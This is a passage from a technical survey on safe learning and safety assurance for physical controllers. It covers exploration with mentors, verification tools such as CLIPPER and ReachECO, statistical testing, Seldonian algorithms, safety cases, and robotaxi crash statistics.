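Reweighting keeps the number of mistakes low. The learner also asks about unfamiliar situations, which limits the harm from each mistake, because an action that was safe in one situation is probably almost as safe in a very similar one.

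If $n$ numbers describe a situation, the regret is bounded by $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions by $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$, ignoring constants and logarithms. For the vehicle, the numbers are distance and speed, so $n = 2$ and the bound on questions is $T^{0.9}$. Over a million steps, which take less than six hours at 50 decisions a second, that is about 250,000 questions. This is a worst-case bound, but it guarantees only a slow decline in how often the agent asks questions.

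### How accurate the learned constraints must be

Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021), in *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, ask how much an agent must learn about danger to control a system safely. They start with a policy that may be unsafe and a constraint set $\mathcal{K}$ of state-action pairs that the agent believes are acceptable. In each state, the controller takes the action in $\mathcal{K}$ that is closest to the policy's choice. They want it to behave exactly as it would if $\mathcal{K}$ were the viable set, which contains every action that leaves a way to avoid failure.

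Their theorem concerns closed sets $\mathcal{K}$ that contain, in each state, the viable action closest to the given policy's choice. With such a set, the controller behaves correctly in every state of the viability kernel if and only if $\mathcal{K}$ contains nothing from the critical set, which consists of the fatal actions that are at least as close to the policy's choice as the closest viable action is.

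For example, when the vehicle is 4 m from the wall and moving toward it at 4 m/s, only full braking at 2 m/s² prevents a collision. If the given policy proposes braking at 1 m/s², the critical set is every braking rate from 0 up to, but not including, 2 m/s². The controller must classify all of these as fatal. It can misclassify accelerating at 1 m/s² as safe, because full braking is closer to the proposal and the controller will choose it first.

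An agent can therefore stay close to the given policy while it learns, without having to map every danger. In a simulation of Heim and colleagues' hovering spaceship, 20 runs were enough to learn a policy that was safe from nearly every viable state. The learned set missed 43% of the viable set, but the actions differed on average from the best ones by only 2% of the available range.

However, the spaceship crashed in four of the 20 runs. The theorem specifies what the agent must know by the end of exploration but does not guarantee safety during it, so this kind of exploration meets none of the three definitions. If the given policy changes during learning, the critical set changes too.

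### What must be known in advance

Methods that do promise safety during learning all need some knowledge that they can't safely collect for themselves:

| Method | What it needs beforehand | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Return policy | A home state and accurate probabilities for the possible dynamics | The calculated chance of return is wrong |
| SafeOpt | Safe starting parameters and a limit on how fast the constraint changes | There is no safe first trial, or a trial reveals nothing about its neighbours |
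| GoSafe | The same, plus frequent measurements of the state | The backup starts too late |
| MASE | An emergency stop that works from every state, and valid margins of error | The agent can enter a state with no safe action |
| Mentor | A mentor who is almost always safe, a learnable class of policies, and similar situations that call for similar actions | The agent either asks constantly or almost certainly causes a catastrophe |

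The emergency stop is the strongest of these assumptions for a physical machine. Wachi and colleagues assume that it returns the system to its starting state from any state with certainty, which removes irreversibility from the problem. A vehicle 4.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s on the dusty floor needs 5 m to stop, so no action can return it safely to its start. MASE could still protect the vehicle by stopping it earlier, but someone would have to work out how early, which is the problem of finding a control-invariant set. Wachi and colleagues suggest that where human intervention is expensive, the agent should learn a policy for returning to the start, which would bring back Moldovan and Abbeel's requirement.

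Learning with a mentor requires similarity. Plaut and colleagues show that without it the agent may have to avoid every mistake, which is impossible even for some policy classes that are otherwise learnable. In exchange, their agent needs no safe policy of its own, no resets and no measurements of safety. They contrast this with two earlier algorithms for unknown constraints, which get no outside help and need all three.

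The mentor result also has a gap that matters for vehicles, because it compares the agent with the mentor in the same sequence of situations, including those the agent's own actions caused. If the vehicle drives itself to 4.5 m at full speed and only then asks the mentor, the mentor can't stop it either, and the crash adds nothing to the regret.

### Experiments on physical machines

Baumann and colleagues tested GoSafe on a Furuta pendulum, a pole that a motor balances by swinging a horizontal arm. The algorithm tuned two controller parameters, and both the arm and the pole had to stay within 90 degrees of their central positions. It spent 20 trials on ordinary SafeOpt and 100 on learning backups before it searched more widely. It had to interrupt most trials in the wider search but found a second safe region with a slightly better policy than any in the first.

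The pole never fell in several complete runs of the algorithm. A competing method that does not penalize failures found a similar policy in 28 trials with 10 failures in one run, and in 18 trials with 7 failures in another. Safety therefore required well over a hundred extra trials for a small gain in performance. The experiment scaled the confidence intervals by a constant factor instead of the one in the theorem and used a simplified global search, so it is stronger evidence for the method than for the theorem.

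More recently, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition*, trained a policy on a physical cart-pole, a cart that balances a pole by moving along a track. Their method, AutoSafe, blends the learner's action with that of a certified fallback:

$$a = (1 - \lambda)\,a_{\text{learner}} + \lambda\,a_{\text{safe}}.$$

The weight $\lambda$ rises from 0 to 1 as the system approaches the edge of its safe region, which also reduces exploration there. At $\lambda = 0.8$, the random variation in the learner's actions has a fifth of its usual spread.

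In simulation, Cao and colleagues counted violations on four tasks, averaged over five random seeds:

| Method | Cart-pole | Glucose control | Quadrotor | Four-legged robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC, no safeguard | 74.4 | 24.4 | 2,437 | 1,896 |
| Lagrangian | 99.2 | 23.6 | 262,756 | 17,825 |
| Barrier-function filter | 43.8 | 13.4 | 877 | 17,502 |
| Switch to fallback at the boundary | 0 | 0 | 50 | 0.2 |
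| AutoSafe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The barrier-function filter was safe in every run when Yun and colleagues tested it with the exact dynamics, but it allowed violations on all four tasks here. AutoSafe also had the highest return on the quadrotor and the four-legged robot, though the switching method did slightly better on glucose control.

On the physical cart-pole, a small onboard computer ran the policy 50 times a second while a workstation sent updates. In three training runs, performance improved and $\lambda$ fell, so the system came to rely less on the fallback. Cao and colleagues describe the interaction as safe, but they report these runs only qualitatively, and the zeros in the table come from simulation. The fallback came from a model of the cart-pole, so the experiment doesn't show safe learning from scratch.

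*Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) uses a 5G testbed instead of a robot. A setting is "safe" if it keeps the mobile network within its service requirements with at least a stated probability. The paper reports that its method, COL, needed up to ten times less data than methods that ignore the network's causal structure. A violation here means poor service, which is easier to reverse than a crash.

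Three runs on one cart-pole, or a few on one pendulum, can show that a method is practical, but they are too few to confirm a low probability of failure.

### Open challenges

The safe starting policy usually comes from a simulator or from expert knowledge. Baumann and colleagues (2023) note that it can perform arbitrarily badly. For example, a robot arm can start with a policy that barely moves it, because that avoids every obstacle. But a drone has to fly in order to learn, so its first policy must already be fairly good.

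COL derives its first safe region from observations of the network in normal operation and a graph of how 220 variables affect one another. It then expands the region by deliberately changing settings. Hammar and colleagues think engineers are more likely to know such a graph than the exact dynamics. This seems plausible for systems with well-documented components. However, observation can reveal a safe region only if the system has already been operating safely.

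Checking the assumed smoothness is harder, because the data can be consistent with a limit that is wrong. Suppose the vehicle brakes from the 4 m mark on the dusty floor, where its deceleration is 1.6 m/s². It stops with a gap of 1.19 m to the wall from an approach speed of 3.0 m/s, and 0.60 m from 3.3 m/s. The gap therefore shrinks by 1.97 m for each additional 1 m/s, just under the assumed limit of 2. Even with perfect measurements, SafeOpt then certifies every speed up to 3.6 m/s. At that speed the vehicle needs 4.05 m to stop, so it hits the wall.

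A larger limit would have prevented this, but it slows learning everywhere. With a limit of 4, the system can certify only an extra 0.15 m/s from the same gap of 0.6 m. Engineers can estimate the limit from data, but only from the region the system has already explored, and the steepest change may lie just outside it.

The theory mostly leaves out the burden of asking for help. Plaut and colleagues count questions but assign them no penalty, and MASE uses a hand-chosen penalty for stopping. A realistic penalty for asking would account for the operator's time, the delay to the task, the chance that a tired operator gives a bad answer, and how long the answer takes. Moldovan and Abbeel put the communication delay to a Mars rover at 16.6 minutes. A rover can stop and wait, but the warehouse vehicle at 4 m/s covers 8 m in two seconds, so it has to ask while it can still stop.

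To decide when to ask, the agent must therefore predict which of its actions are irreversible. Plaut and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can earn nearly as much reward as the mentor, while asking for help less and less often, when some actions are irreversible and the agent gets only one attempt.

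## Safety of the trained controller after deployment

A learner cannot do damage while it trains in a simulator or on recorded runs, so some researchers require safety only of the deployed policy. In *SMC-ES*, Curcio, Mancini and Tronci (2026) say that a system needs safe exploration if it learns on the physical machine, but not if it learns in simulation, where the hazards of training are confined to the simulator.

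Because the trained policy no longer changes, engineers can try to prove that it never fails, test it on many runs, or use data to check that it is unlikely to be worse than the policy it replaces.

### Bounding every reachable state

A safety filter corrects a policy while it runs. Formal verification aims to prove in advance that the policy needs no correction. The usual method follows the closed loop, which is the policy and the physical system together:

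1. Start with the set of all states in which a run can begin.
2. Compute a set that contains every state the system could be in one time step later, under the policy's actions and any disturbance within stated bounds.
3. Repeat this until the end of the run, and check that no set overlaps the failure set.

The computed sets are usually larger than the true ones because they have to be simple shapes such as boxes, and this can cause false alarms. Suppose the vehicle's policy starts full braking half a metre earlier than necessary, which is 4.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s and 1.5 m at 2 m/s. A single box around these two states also contains the state 1.5 m from the wall at 4 m/s, where a crash is certain. The check therefore fails, although no run ever reaches that state. Splitting the box into narrow bands of speed removes the false alarm but creates more boxes to track.

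*Closing the Loop* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) automates this splitting with a tool called CLIPPER. CLIPPER replaces the neural network and the equations of motion with upper and lower linear bounds. If the bounds are too loose to rule out failure, it splits the problem in two and tightens the bounds on each part. It can split the range of a state variable at any time step, or the range of a neuron's input. A graphics processor handles many parts at once.

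They tested CLIPPER and five other tools on 12 problems from a 2025 verification competition. In four of these, sampled runs indicated that the controller doesn't meet its specification. The table shows the time needed to certify the other eight:

| System | State variables | Time steps | CLIPPER | Fastest other tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 6 | 50 | 0.5 s | 10 s |
| Mechanical oscillator | 4 | 20 | 0.7 s | 2 s |
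| Unicycle | 4 | 50 | 79 s | 13 s |
| Attitude control | 6 | 30 | 3.5 s | 2.4 s |
| Navigation 1 | 4 | 30 | 865 s | 265 s |
| Navigation 2 | 4 | 30 | 106 s | 7 s |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 50 | Not certified | Not certified |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 40 | Not certified | Not certified |

CLIPPER certified more systems than any other tool, but none of the certified systems had more than six state variables. Akinwande and colleagues also modeled each system's continuous motion in discrete time steps, so their certificates don't cover the states between steps, when a fast vehicle might hit something.

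Barrier certificates apply the idea behind barrier functions to a fixed policy, so engineers don't have to track sets of states through time. A barrier certificate is a function of the state that is low wherever a run can begin, high throughout the failure set, and never increases as the system moves (Samari, Abate and colleagues, 2026, *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*). Finding one proves that no run can reach failure, but a search that finds none doesn't show whether the policy is safe.

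### Repairing a controller that fails verification

When verification fails, engineers want to fix the policy without breaking the parts that work. *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers* (Kresse, Vertovec et al., 2026) explains why two obvious remedies are inadequate. Blocking the last action before a failure can be too late, as with the vehicle at 4.5 m on the dusty floor. Retraining changes the policy everywhere, so it may introduce new failures.

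Their method, ReachECO, applies to controllers that divide the state space into a finite number of cells and take one fixed action in each. It works as follows:

1. Follow the boxes forward until the policy's action in one of them might lead to failure.
2. Look for a different action with a safe continuation. If there is none, go back one time step and look for an action that keeps the system safe for one step longer.
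3. Choose one action for each cell so that all the requirements found so far hold together, while staying close to the original policy.
4. Resume verification from the earliest time step that the changes affect.

Kresse and colleagues prove that the procedure always terminates, returning either a certified policy or "unknown". A certified policy is safe for the stated number of steps, or forever if the computed sets stop growing. The bounds also cover the motion between time steps. The search finds a repair whenever the method's bounds can certify one, provided that it considers every action and its solver has enough time.

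They tested ReachECO on three simulated tasks:

| Task | Controllers certified | Running time | Cells changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control | 5 of 5 | 19 s on average | About 13% |
| Spacecraft docking | 3 of 3 | 15, 23 and 65 minutes | 5, 0 and 3,309 |
| Car among obstacles | 1 of 1 | 42 s | 39 |

For cruise control, the certificates hold for unlimited time. When the method was also given in advance the states that make a collision unavoidable, the average time fell to 2 seconds and the share of the policy that changed fell to about 8%. Two retraining methods given the same information changed 48% and 97% of the policy. A third, given only the failure set, produced no controller that was safe in every test run.

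No entrant in the 2025 competition certified the full starting region for the docking problem. Kresse and colleagues certified a region larger than that, following the system for more than 850 time steps. However, they used their own controllers, which take a fixed action in each cell and so are much easier to verify than an ordinary neural network. One of these controllers was safe in only 76% of test runs before the repair.

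The car's original controller had no failures in 1,000 test runs, but verification found a possible failure after three time steps. The test runs almost never visited some of the cells that ReachECO then changed. The experiment doesn't show whether the tests missed a rare failure or the verification bounds produced a false alarm.

All three systems have few state variables, and Kresse and colleagues derived the bounds on motion separately for each. They consider handling larger systems the most important challenge. Running time also depends heavily on prior knowledge. On a smaller version of the cruise-control task, it ranged from 3 seconds when the unavoidable collisions were given in advance to 163 seconds when they were neither given nor learned.

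### Testing on sampled runs

The car's 1,000 clean runs are still evidence, provided they are a random sample of the conditions that matter. Suppose a policy fails on each run with probability $p$, independently of the other runs. The probability of $n$ clean runs is then $(1-p)^n$. If $p$ is at least 1%, the probability of 299 clean runs is at most

$$0.99^{299} \approx 0.0495.$$

A total of 299 runs without failure support a reliability of at least 99% with 95% confidence. The confidence refers to the test, which a policy that fails on exactly 1% of runs would still pass about one time in 20.

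For other numbers of runs, we solve $(1-p)^n = 0.05$. When $p$ is small, this gives

$$p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

The car's 1,000 clean runs are therefore compatible with a failure rate of up to about 0.3%. Supporting a rate of one in a million requires three million clean runs, which would take more than eight years for a fleet that makes 1,000 runs a day.

Engineers have to set the number of test runs and the number of allowed failures before testing starts. Supporting 99% reliability takes 299 runs if no failures are allowed and 473 if one is. If they instead restart the count after every failure until they get 299 successful runs in a row, even a bad policy will eventually pass.

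Statistical model checking applies this kind of reasoning to simulated runs and a precisely stated requirement. Curcio and colleagues combine it with policy search in their algorithm, SMC-ES, which alternates between two stages:

1. Search for a policy that meets the requirement in a small collection of scenarios, each made up of a starting state and a sequence of disturbances. The search tries random changes to the policy's parameters and moves towards those that do better.
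2. Test the policy on new random scenarios. If any of them fail, add failed scenarios to the collection and search again.

Passing the test certifies, with confidence at least $1-\delta$, that a policy violates the requirement in at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of scenarios. The requirement includes safety and a minimum reward. In the experiments, $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ were both 1%, for which the formula above requires 459 runs in a row without a violation. The certified policies completed well over 1,000.

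Curcio and colleagues tested SMC-ES on simulated walking and running robots from the Gymnasium and Safety Gymnasium benchmarks. It produced certified policies for all the tasks reported, including six that reward speed but impose a speed limit, and for versions with noisy sensors and motors. For a humanoid, the certified minimum reward was 12,240, higher than the best average reward among the other methods, 11,888. For a four-legged robot, the certified minimum was 6,505, well below the best average of 10,133.

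Most policies from ordinary training fail such a test. Curcio and colleagues applied its safety part to 25 published policies for four robots, and 19 failed.

The certificates guarantee less than some of the paper's wording suggests. Curcio and colleagues write that the humanoid never falls, whatever its starting state, but the certificate only limits falls to 1% of scenarios. Repeated testing also lowers the confidence. Each test has up to a 1% chance of passing a policy that it should reject, and SMC-ES tests new candidates until one passes. After ten tests, the chance that a bad policy has passed could be almost 10%, but the paper's proof applies the guarantee for a single test to the policy the algorithm returns. Setting $\delta = 0.1\%$ for each of the ten tests would keep the total at most 1% and raise the minimum number of clean runs per test only from 459 to 688.

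Computation is a bigger obstacle. Training the humanoid took 16.6 hours on up to 1,000 processors, which Curcio and colleagues estimate is equivalent to 10,911 hours on one. The standard methods took 5 to 20 hours on one graphics processor. All the results come from simulation.

### Releasing only probable improvements

Engineers may lack a simulator they trust but have records of a policy already in use. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh, in *High Confidence Policy Improvement* (2015), use such records to propose new policies. They guarantee that the algorithm has at most a probability $\delta$ of returning a policy that performs below a chosen minimum. Kang and colleagues adopt the same guarantee for their buses.

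Thomas, da Silva and colleagues (2017), in *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved*, extend this idea to any measure of undesirable behaviour. If an algorithm $a$ turns data $D$ into a policy, they require

$$\Pr\big(g(a(D)) \le 0\big) \ge 1 - \delta,$$

where $g$ is positive for unacceptable policies. To avoid releasing a policy that is worse than the old one, $g$ can be the average harm under the new policy minus the average harm under the old. They call algorithms that meet such requirements Seldonian, after a character in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation*.

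*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025), which applies the framework to language models, describes the usual steps:

1. Split the data into two parts.
2. Use the first part to choose a candidate.
3. Use the second part to compute an upper bound on $g$ that holds with probability $1-\delta$.
4. Return the candidate if the bound is zero or less, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

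The data are split because the search picks the policy that looks best on the first part, and some of that apparent quality is luck. Suppose the warehouse vehicle's old policy is known to average 0.10 wall contacts per run. On the second part of the data, the candidate policy has an estimated average of 0.07 but an upper bound of 0.12, so the old policy stays in use. If more data bring the bound down to 0.09, the candidate can replace the old policy.

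Thomas, da Silva and colleagues tested their Seldonian algorithm on a simulation of insulin treatment for type 1 diabetes. A standard learning algorithm often proposed treatments that made dangerously low blood sugar more common, even though its reward penalised this. The Seldonian algorithm never did so in 200 trials, and three to six months of data were enough for it to find improvements. From those trials alone, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of only about 1.5% on the rate of harmful changes.

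*Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) presents a method that lets a learned policy abstain from some decisions and leaves those to the old policy. The method releases the combined policy only if a lower confidence bound on its improvement over the old one is above zero. In more than 2,000 repetitions on synthetic data, the method returned a policy worse than the old one at most 5% of the time.

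Comparing a new policy with the old one does not show that either is safe enough. If the old policy hits a wall on 2% of runs, a new policy that does the same can pass. The risk of accepting at least one bad policy also grows with every update. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement"* (Thomas, 2017) corrects the bound on this risk over $k$ rounds from $2\delta$ to $k\delta$. With $\delta = 5\%$, the corrected bound reaches 100% after 20 rounds.

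### When conditions change

A proof that assumes a deceleration of at least 2 m/s² no longer applies on the dusty floor. Engineers can verify the policy for a wider range of floors, but the policy must then allow for the worst of them, as a safety filter must.

The model itself may also be uncertain. Samari and colleagues note that the mismatch between a learned model and the real system is hard to quantify. Some methods avoid the model and derive guarantees directly from recorded data, but they still need assumptions about states and runs that the data don't contain, such as a limit on how fast the dynamics change from one state to the next. SafeOpt makes a similar assumption about its constraint.

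Statistical guarantees depend on how often each condition occurs. Suppose the vehicle always fails on wet floors and never fails on dry ones, and 0.5% of test runs are on wet floors. Its true failure rate is then below 1%, and it has a 22% chance of passing the 299-run test. If a leaking roof later makes the floor wet on 10% of runs, the failure rate rises to 10%, even though the policy hasn't changed. This change in conditions is called distribution shift, and *Science of Safe AI* describes statistical verification as brittle when it occurs.

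Adding noise during testing protects only against similar noise. Curcio and colleagues added small random errors to the sensor readings, with a standard deviation of 1% and a new value at every time step. These errors do not represent a sensor that always reads 5% too low. Moving from simulation to hardware can also change several conditions at once.

A run-time monitor can check some of the assumptions while the system operates. Under the model, half a second of full braking should slow the vehicle by 1 m/s, but on the dusty floor it slows by only 0.8 m/s. If the monitor detects this with 8 m left, the vehicle can still stop, but 4 m is too little because the vehicle needs 5 m to stop from 4 m/s. The monitor therefore has to test the brakes early, and it needs a fallback that still works under the new conditions.

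Conformal prediction turns past errors into a safety margin without a model of the dynamics. Suppose the vehicle predicts its stopping distance, and engineers record how far it overshoots the prediction in 99 stops. They take the 95th smallest error as the margin. If the next stop comes from the same conditions, its error exceeds the margin with probability at most 5%. This probability is averaged over possible sets of 99 records, so errors can exceed the margin from a particular set more than 5% of the time.

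*Conformal Policy Control* (2026) applies conformal methods to policies and, like the Seldonian framework, turns a user's chosen level of risk directly into a limit on the algorithm. It points out that a Seldonian algorithm can certify only the solution it returns itself, and cannot regulate one that someone else trained. Conformal methods could therefore be useful to a warehouse that buys its controller from a supplier. But the usual guarantee requires new runs to resemble the recorded ones. If the floor becomes slippery, errors can exceed the margin far more than 5% of the time.

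### Open challenges

Verification is hardest to extend to perception. The warehouse vehicle's policy receives two numbers, distance and speed, but a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels would give it 10,000. The proof would also need a mathematical description of every image a wall could produce, in any light and through a dirty lens. *Science of Safe AI* notes that properties that depend on what an image means usually have no such description. It calls for new kinds of certification for systems that closely connect perception and control, such as aircraft autopilots that use cameras.

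Representative test conditions are difficult to define. The workshop's participants found that engineers lack good measures of how much of the relevant world a set of tests covers. Engineers can search for rare failures, which is more efficient than waiting for them to appear by chance. But runs from such a search are not a random sample, so their failure rate does not estimate the rate in use, and the $3/n$ rule doesn't apply to them. Estimating that rate still requires random runs, which are informative only if engineers know how often each condition will occur in use.

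Detecting a shift takes time even when the system can measure its own errors. Suppose a conformal margin fails on 5% of stops in normal conditions and on 20% after the floor changes. An alarm set to sound after four or more failures in 20 stops has a 1.6% chance of sounding over 20 stops in normal conditions, but only a 59% chance of sounding within the first 20 stops after the change.

A deployed system often can't measure its errors because it has no ground truth to compare against, which *Science of Safe AI* identifies as the main limit on run-time monitoring. If a vehicle's camera mistakes a glass wall for an open corridor, the images may look normal, and the policy will act correctly for a corridor. A second sensor, such as ultrasound, could reveal the error by giving a conflicting reading, but it would not help with an obstacle that both sensors miss.

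## Safety as an acceptably low risk of harm

If a vehicle's camera mistakes a glass wall for an open corridor, the warehouse operator can reduce the danger without changing the policy, by putting a stripe on the glass, fencing off the aisle or lowering the speed limit. Safety engineers count all these measures toward safety because they judge the whole system in its setting. *On the Meaning of AI Safety* (Habli, 2024) accordingly defines AI safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI".

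### Risk and the whole system

A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a vehicle that fails to stop in time. Risk combines the probability of the harm with its severity. Suppose the warehouse vehicle fails to stop in time on one run in 10,000, and the fleet makes 1,000 runs a day. In an aisle without people, the fleet dents a wall about every ten days. In an aisle where one failure in ten injures a worker, it causes an injury about every 100 days. The risk is very different in the two aisles, even though the policy and its failure rate are the same.

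The definition includes the word "unacceptable" because engineers can rarely rule out harm altogether. The National Academies stress that the tolerable level of risk depends on context. The same aircraft has different tolerable risks in commercial and military use, and the Wright brothers accepted risks that passengers today would not. For electronic controls, engineers often express the required reliability as a safety integrity level. Traffic lights might need level 1, while a fly-by-wire flight control system needs level 4, with more redundancy and stricter testing.

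A risk estimate applies only under stated operating conditions. For automated vehicles, these conditions are called the operational design domain. The warehouse vehicle's might be dry, level indoor floors. Engineers write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe for a given use in a given environment. Habli values safety cases because they let other people examine the assumptions and judge how much to trust the evidence.

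### Standards written for cars with drivers

Koopman and Widen (2024), in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles*, compare the definitions in three industry standards:

- ISO 26262 defines safety as the absence of unreasonable risk, but its hazards come only from malfunctions. It implicitly assumes that a vehicle that does exactly what its designers intended is safe.
- ISO 21448 adds hazards that occur without a malfunction, for example because a sensor has limited range or the specification is incomplete.
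- UL 4600, written for autonomous vehicles, considers the vehicle's overall risk and includes damage to property and the environment.

Overall risk matters because many small risks add up. Manufacturers usually assess hazards one at a time, and ISO 26262 does not explicitly require them to calculate the total risk. If a vehicle has 200 hazards and each causes harm on one run in ten million, the vehicle will cause harm on about one run in 50,000.

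Koopman and Widen argue that these definitions are inadequate when there is no human driver. ISO 26262 rates a hazard partly by its controllability, which is hard to assess without a driver. The machine must also cope with unfamiliar situations, notice when conditions exceed the vehicle's limits, make room for other road users and obey the law, all of which a driver would otherwise do.

The San Francisco fire department reported 74 incidents in which robotaxis interfered with its work. A robotaxi that stops in its lane because it cannot handle a situation may avoid a crash and still block a fire engine. Nobody definitively showed that these incidents injured anyone, but a delayed fire engine puts at risk people who may be nowhere near the robotaxi.

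Koopman and Widen propose that a system is acceptable if it meets all its safety constraints, as shown by a safety case. A safety constraint is any limit that stakeholders place on risk or on other aspects of the system. One constraint would usually limit total risk. Another might require a robotaxi to clear the lane for a fire engine, regardless of the collision risk its software estimates. They also drop the phrase "in a given environment" from the definition of a safety case, so the vehicle must respond acceptably even outside its intended operating conditions.

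This brings safety engineering closer to the constraint-based definitions used in machine learning. But some of these constraints, such as not concentrating test driving in vulnerable neighbourhoods, are hard to write as conditions on a vehicle's state.

### From a hazard to a safety argument

*Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (July 2025) presents AMLAS-RL, a method from the University of York for building a safety argument for a learned controller. It adapts an earlier method for supervised learning, in which models learn from labelled examples. The paper's example is a simulated delivery vehicle that must reach a goal while avoiding one obstacle and eight unsafe zones that could damage its cargo. The method has six stages:

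1. **Scoping.** Engineers identify hazards and turn them into requirements. A hazard study finds that about 20 time steps in unsafe zones put the cargo at substantial risk, so 20 becomes the limit. Collisions matter partly because staff face danger when they retrieve a damaged vehicle, so at most 10% of missions may end in one. At least 60% of missions must reach the goal before the energy runs out.
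2. **Requirements for the learned component.** Engineers translate the system's requirements into requirements on the policy. Here they stay the same, because the policy has complete control of the vehicle.
3. **Data.** A reinforcement learner generates its own data, so this stage produces plans for training and testing instead of a dataset. The simulator must match the real dynamics and cover the operating conditions. A separate team writes a verification plan that the developers cannot see.
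4. **Learning.** The developers train the policy and record their choices, including the reward function. They then run their own tests.
5. **Verification.** The separate team tests the policy on random missions and on missions that start close to the obstacle. It also builds a simplified probabilistic model from 5,000 runs and checks the requirements on that model.
6. **Deployment.** Engineers test the policy as part of the whole delivery system and log its errors.

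Each stage fills in a template argument with the evidence collected, and these arguments contribute to the safety case. The example produced the following evidence:

| | Required | Developers' test | Random missions | Starts near obstacle | Model checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal reached in time | at least 60% | 60.2% | 60.8% | 57.6% | 60.4% |
| Average steps in unsafe zones | at most 20 per mission | 15.94 | 15.51 | 23.48 | 17.52 |
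| Collisions | at most 10% | 7.56% | 5.4% | 7.6% | 5.8% |

The vehicle missed two requirements when it started near the obstacle. The paper therefore advises returning to stage 3, and only outlines stage 6. Deployment tests might show, for instance, that the vehicle always drives in reverse under the policy, which could be dangerous depending on how it carries its cargo.

The example shows the value of separate verification, but its evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. The 20-step limit applies to each mission, but the tests report only an average, so many missions could have exceeded it. The success rate also barely meets the 60% requirement. A policy that succeeds on only 59% of missions would score 60.2% or better in more than a fifth of 1,000-mission tests.

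The translation from requirements to formulas also contains errors. The paper's formula for reaching the goal refers to the collision state, and the formula for collisions refers to the goal. Its reward formula subtracts a negative penalty, so a collision would add 10 points. The results suggest that these are misprints and that the software was correct. But a safety argument depends on this translation, because a proof about the wrong formula would not show that the system meets the requirement.

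### What machine learning lacks

The National Academies find that current machine-learning components fall short of safety-critical standards. These components rely on statistical assumptions that discount rare events, and they cannot guarantee consistent performance across all operating conditions. Their report compares the 97% accuracy of a leading image classifier with a common baseline for safety-critical systems, an error rate of $10^{-9}$.

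This comparison is only rough, because one wrong label does not necessarily cause harm. It does show why the report wants engineers to build systems that stay safe when a component fails. If a detector misses 3% of obstacles, six detectors with independent errors would all miss the same obstacle with probability

$$0.03^6 \approx 7 \times 10^{-10}.$$

Real detectors rarely have independent errors, since dust or darkness can affect several at once.

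The report lists four abilities that learned components need:

- Uncertainty quantification: the component can tell how reliable each individual prediction is.
- Traceability: engineers can trace an error to the training data or to a breach of the operating conditions.
- Competence modelling: the component detects inputs outside the range it has learned to handle.
- Robustness: the component stays accurate under a known range of disturbances.

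Engineers can test a conventional component against a written functional specification, whereas a learned component has training examples as its specification. The National Academies note that "coverage" is hard to define for camera images, because every image differs from every other in thousands of pixel values. Some safety standards explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning.

### Measuring risk in use

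Once vehicles are in service, engineers can count the harm directly. This measures the whole system, including the sensors, the remote staff and the way other drivers react. The main difficulty is the distance required. Kalra and Paddock calculated in 2016 that autonomous vehicles would need to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than that of human drivers. This is the $3/n$ rule with miles in place of test runs. For a human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles,

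$$n \approx \frac{3}{1.09 \times 10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives the US rate for 2018 as 1.13, which would lower the distance to about 265 million.

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, reports that its fleet has now driven about that far, with 271.3 million miles without a human driver up to June 2026. But the calculation assumes no deaths, and Tucson.com's *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* describes one in September 2025. A motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo vehicle, fell, and died after another car hit him. With one death, the same test requires about 435 million miles. Waymo does not yet have enough miles to analyse fatal crashes separately, according to Clubic's *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles*.

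Less severe crashes are more frequent, so they provide better evidence. Besides Waymo's own analysis, there is *Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026), a study from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), the research institute of US car insurers. A third comparison, summarised in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), uses insurance claims.

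| Study | Driverless miles | Comparison group | Difference from human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271.3 million, to June 2026 | Police-reported crashes on similar roads in the same five areas | 82% fewer injury crashes, 95% fewer with serious injury or death |
| Teoh and colleagues | About 50 million, 2021–2024 | Police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, without freeways | 68% fewer police-reportable crashes |
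| Insurance claims | 25.3 million | Claims involving human drivers | 88% fewer property-damage claims, 92% fewer injury claims |

The IIHS study also found 81% fewer injury crashes per mile, as Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) reports. This is close to Waymo's own figure, but the study is only partly independent. Although the researchers do not work for Waymo, they used mileage data from the company and crash descriptions from reports that operators must file. Those reports include very minor contact, so Teoh and colleagues judged whether a reasonable person would have reported the contact to the police. Only 22% of 736 crashes met this standard, and the rate for Waymo is based on 64 of them, according to Carrier Management (2026).

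The results also depend on the comparison group. Critics quoted by Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026) object that the average human-driven fleet includes old cars, so the figures may mostly show the benefit of automatic emergency braking. But in the insurance comparison, Waymo still had 86% fewer property-damage claims and 90% fewer injury claims than the latest generation of human-driven cars.

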